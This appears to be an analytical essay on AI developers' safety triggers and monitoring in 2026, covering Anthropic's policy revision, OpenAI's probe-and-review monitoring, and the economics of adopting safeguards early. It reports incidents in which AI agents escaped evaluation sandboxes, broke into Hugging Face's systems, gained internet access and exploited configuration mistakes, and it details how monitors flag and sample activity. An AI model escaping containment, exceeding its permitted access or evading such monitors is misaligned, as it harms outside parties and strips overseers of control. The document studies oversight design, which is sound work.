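| Unclear results | Not mentioned | The condition counts as met if the top of the 95% range reaches 50% |
| Action | Appropriate safeguards | A monitor checks every session in which the model uses tools |
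| Deadline | As soon as practicable | Within 48 hours, or the sessions stop |
| Exceptions | At management's discretion | Only by the board, with published reasons |

The rule for unclear results matters most when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose a model solves 42 of 100 tasks, which gives a range of about 32% to 52%. A company that acts only on proof of danger would do nothing and would have reason to avoid further testing. Under the rule in the table, the company must act, but it can try to lift the restriction by testing more. If the model solved 42% of 400 tasks, the top of the range would fall to about 47%.

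OpenAI followed a rule like this with its Astra model. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened its controls and paused any work on Astra that did not meet them, although it had not finished evaluating the model.

A capability threshold would not have caught OpenAI's July incident, in which agents running on a different model escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Developers therefore also need triggers based on incidents, including those at other companies. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three cases of unauthorised access that it reported at the end of July.

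### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to halting work on a model if tests showed that it might cross certain risk thresholds. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new version, Anthropic will not stop developing a model it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one.

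Anthropic said it had hoped other companies would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws, but this had happened only in part. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company also blamed a shift in government priorities towards competitiveness, and a spokesperson said it had always expected to revise the policy quickly. The argument about other companies has some force, because one careful company's pause does not remove a danger that its rivals are also creating. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

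The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes future coordination between companies and governments harder. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it had to choose. He also notes that the old policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and that lawmakers later put the idea into state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act). The policy also made Anthropic install its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 before anyone had shown that the model needed them, which is good evidence that a trigger can lead a company to adopt a safeguard earlier.

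The exception for competitors' releases weakens the trigger more than it may seem. If every company adopted it, the first to release a dangerous model would free the others from their obligation to stop. Only the leading company would ever have to stop, and it would know that a rival could catch up at any time.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. In a second post, thezvi calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Some of the goals are specific, though. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that does at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. The page preserves the original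 wording, so readers can check whether Anthropic lowered its standard. But the goal is not a trigger, because missing it would not have obliged Anthropic to do anything.

Developers also need to be able to revise their policies. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI is rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it. Old thresholds may well need changing by then, but that is also when developers are most tempted to loosen them. A developer could apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to models whose training starts after the announcement, so that it couldn't loosen a rule to release a finished model.

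The new version of Anthropic's safety framework may still have some effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the framework in November.

### OpenAI's changes of August 2026

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behaviour but misjudged where they were needed. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, the internal use and reinforcement learning of its most capable models. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes* reports that OpenAI later admitted the monitors were not running in the evaluations where the incident began.

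Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the rules that followed. OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

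OpenAI's monitoring starts with activation probes that check every token the model writes. The probes pass suspicious cases to language models, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If monitored work made up 30% of a company's computing, its total computing bill would rise by 6%. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026).

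Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will cause some needless pauses, but staff don't have to prove that a model is misbehaving before they act.

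OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. Many other workloads stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, so the incident and Astra's abilities both contributed to the timing.

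On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

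By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of its coding tool Codex. A language model reviews the most sensitive work directly, without probes screening it first, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For other work, the language model reviews the activity that the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. The random sample can reveal bad sessions that a review of flagged activity alone would miss. If the probes missed 40 bad sessions in a month, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one.

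In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model now needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI can also now stop research workloads faster. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a central control that stops a workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the team running it hasn't built its own off switch.

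### Anthropic's response

Anthropic had strengthened its security in the spring but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. After the July incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also built the real-time escape detector described earlier and searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden systems, but models had exploited several configuration mistakes.

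Before restarting the outside evaluations, Anthropic asked the organisations that run them to accept new rules. They must check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the model's actions as they happen. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

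Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it adapted the detector for training, so that the model would not be rewarded for evading it. Leaving flagged attempts out of the training data, for example, would remove the penalty for getting caught, but the model could still learn from the attempts that the detector missed.

The two companies' responses were similar in outline but differ in what happens after an alarm:

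| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where monitoring fell short | Internal cybersecurity evaluations | Evaluations, especially outside ones |
| Training paused | Latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Higher-risk environments, for several weeks |
| After an alarm | Staff pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
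| Condition for restarting | The workload meets the new security standard | The new detector is running, or a person has reviewed the environment |

Anthropic's method leaves a model no time to do further damage, but every false alarm ends a task. OpenAI's gives staff time to investigate a long series of actions, but the activity may continue for up to an hour after monitoring first flags it. A developer could use both methods, with automatic blocking for the clearest signs of escape.

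### Does an emergency cost more?

People who favour early adoption often argue that a developer will pay more if it waits for an incident. This is plausible, since in an emergency other work has to stop while the developer installs the safeguard. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the workloads met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Experts whom Fortune consulted estimated that investigating the hack took $4 million to $15 million in computing alone.

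A developer pays for an emergency only if one happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor costs $8 million to install and run for a year and would prevent a certain kind of incident. Without the monitor, an incident would cost the company $32 million in halted work, investigation and hurried installation. That is four times the cost of adopting the monitor early, so early adoption saves money on average only if the chance of an incident that year is above 25%.

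OpenAI's own figures also support the claim less than one might expect. A 20% overhead for a year uses about as much computing as ten weeks of the monitored work. Stopping that work for two weeks would idle only a fifth as much. Engineers would also lose time and products would come out later, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of the total loss.

OpenAI already had its new monitoring in place during the September incident and caught the problem within minutes, but it still stopped training for 11 days, almost as long as in August. Early adoption seems to have done much more to protect outsiders than to reduce delays to OpenAI's training. These are only two incidents, though, and they differed in severity.

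Planned delays are expensive too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. The company has also moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the six extra weeks were not a response to an incident but still described "costly delays". Anthropic is at least using the planned delay to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that will better protect its models from theft.

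Defenders of waiting reply, with some justification, that an incident supplies evidence nobody had earlier. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running, and the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. It could not have run that test without the recording. OpenAI reported this result itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's incident that it needed to strengthen the sandbox itself, as well as the settings around it.

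The incidents mostly changed how likely people thought such events were. Neither company discovered a new kind of safeguard. OpenAI was already monitoring its coding agents, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs was elementary. In earlier reports, Anthropic had described both of the faults it blames for its models' behaviour.

One incident can justify a large change in belief. Suppose the company in the example thinks there is a 90% chance that serious incidents happen once in ten years on average, and a 10% chance that they happen once a year. It would then put the chance of an incident in the coming year at about 15%. If an incident happens within that year, the company should raise its probability for the higher rate from 10% to about 42%, and its estimate of the chance of another incident in the following year to about 32%.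 Its break-even point of 25% lies between the two yearly estimates, so it has a sound financial reason to wait for the first incident before installing the monitor.

### Why a company's own interest leads it to wait

That calculation leaves out damage to outsiders. If the incident would also cost them $48 million, the total loss is $80 million, and the monitor is worthwhile once the chance of an incident is above 10%. At 15%, installing the monitor before the first incident would benefit society overall, but even a careful, well-informed company would do better to wait.

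Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the same gap in a model where industries can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some of them can't switch back. Each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe. Leaving out the technology's growth, an industry should adopt when:

**yearly gain > μ × λ × expected irreversible loss**

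Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes a disaster. Suppose μ starts at 50%, λ is 0.5, the yearly gain from adoption is $4 million and the expected loss from a disaster is $80 million. Society should wait until μ has fallen to 10%, which takes about 4.4 years without a disaster. A company that bears a quarter of the loss will adopt the technology when μ reaches 40%, after about ten months.

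Acemoglu and Lensman analyze the release of a risky technology rather than the adoption of safeguards, but their analysis is relevant here because a company that releases a model without a safeguard has postponed that safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and would halve the loss. When μ is 40%, it saves society an expected $8 million a year but saves the company only $2 million, which is less than it costs, so the company will leave it out. They also find that a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly, because the possible damage grows with its abilities.

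Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which is also about release, the developer can instead learn by releasing an AI system to a limited group first. The developer tests too little or releases too widely because it does not fully count the harm to others and is more optimistic than society about how much harm there will be.

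An optimistic developer may skip a worthwhile safeguard even if it has to pay for all the damage from an accident. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent an accident that would do $500 million of damage. Society puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100, for an expected loss of $5 million. The developer puts it at 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $500,000, so it declines to buy the safeguard. A regulator could correct this by charging the developer ten times the damage, but only if it knew exactly how optimistic the developer was. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to require a limited test, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release.

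### What can make companies move sooner

Liability is the most direct way to make a company count other people's losses, but optimism, as the example shows, and the possibility of bankruptcy both weaken it. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. This leaves developers to pay more of any claim themselves, but it also means no insurer is demanding safeguards as a condition of cover.

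Reputation has had visible effects on AI companies. OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public are on hold, and chief executive Sam Altman has called a listing this year "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Reputation also affects recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, though this is his own account of his company's influence. Investors can also apply the opposite pressure. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to a report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

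Outsiders can only judge the precautions they know about. In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic did not think it needed to slow down. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its training for several weeks.

Laws can require companies to disclose more and can attach real consequences to triggers. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning a new technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough. Amodei wants legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. If a developer may not release a model until a safeguard works, it loses sales every week the safeguard is late, so it has a financial reason to build the safeguard early.

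Companies also say that they can't slow down alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers to stop and to verify that the others had stopped too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta later signed a letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism for such a slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable rules, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

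The argument that a company can't act alone is much stronger for long pauses than for most safeguards. A company that stops training for a year may lose its lead, but monitoring its own evaluations only uses some computing power and requires no agreement with other companies. Even for pauses, companies have more freedom than they sometimes claim. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read Anthropic's October share prospectus as saying that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, the company delayed its next model by six weeks on its own.

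Verification could begin inside each company. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who can see test results and alerts in real time can tell whether a trigger condition has been met and whether the company did what it promised.
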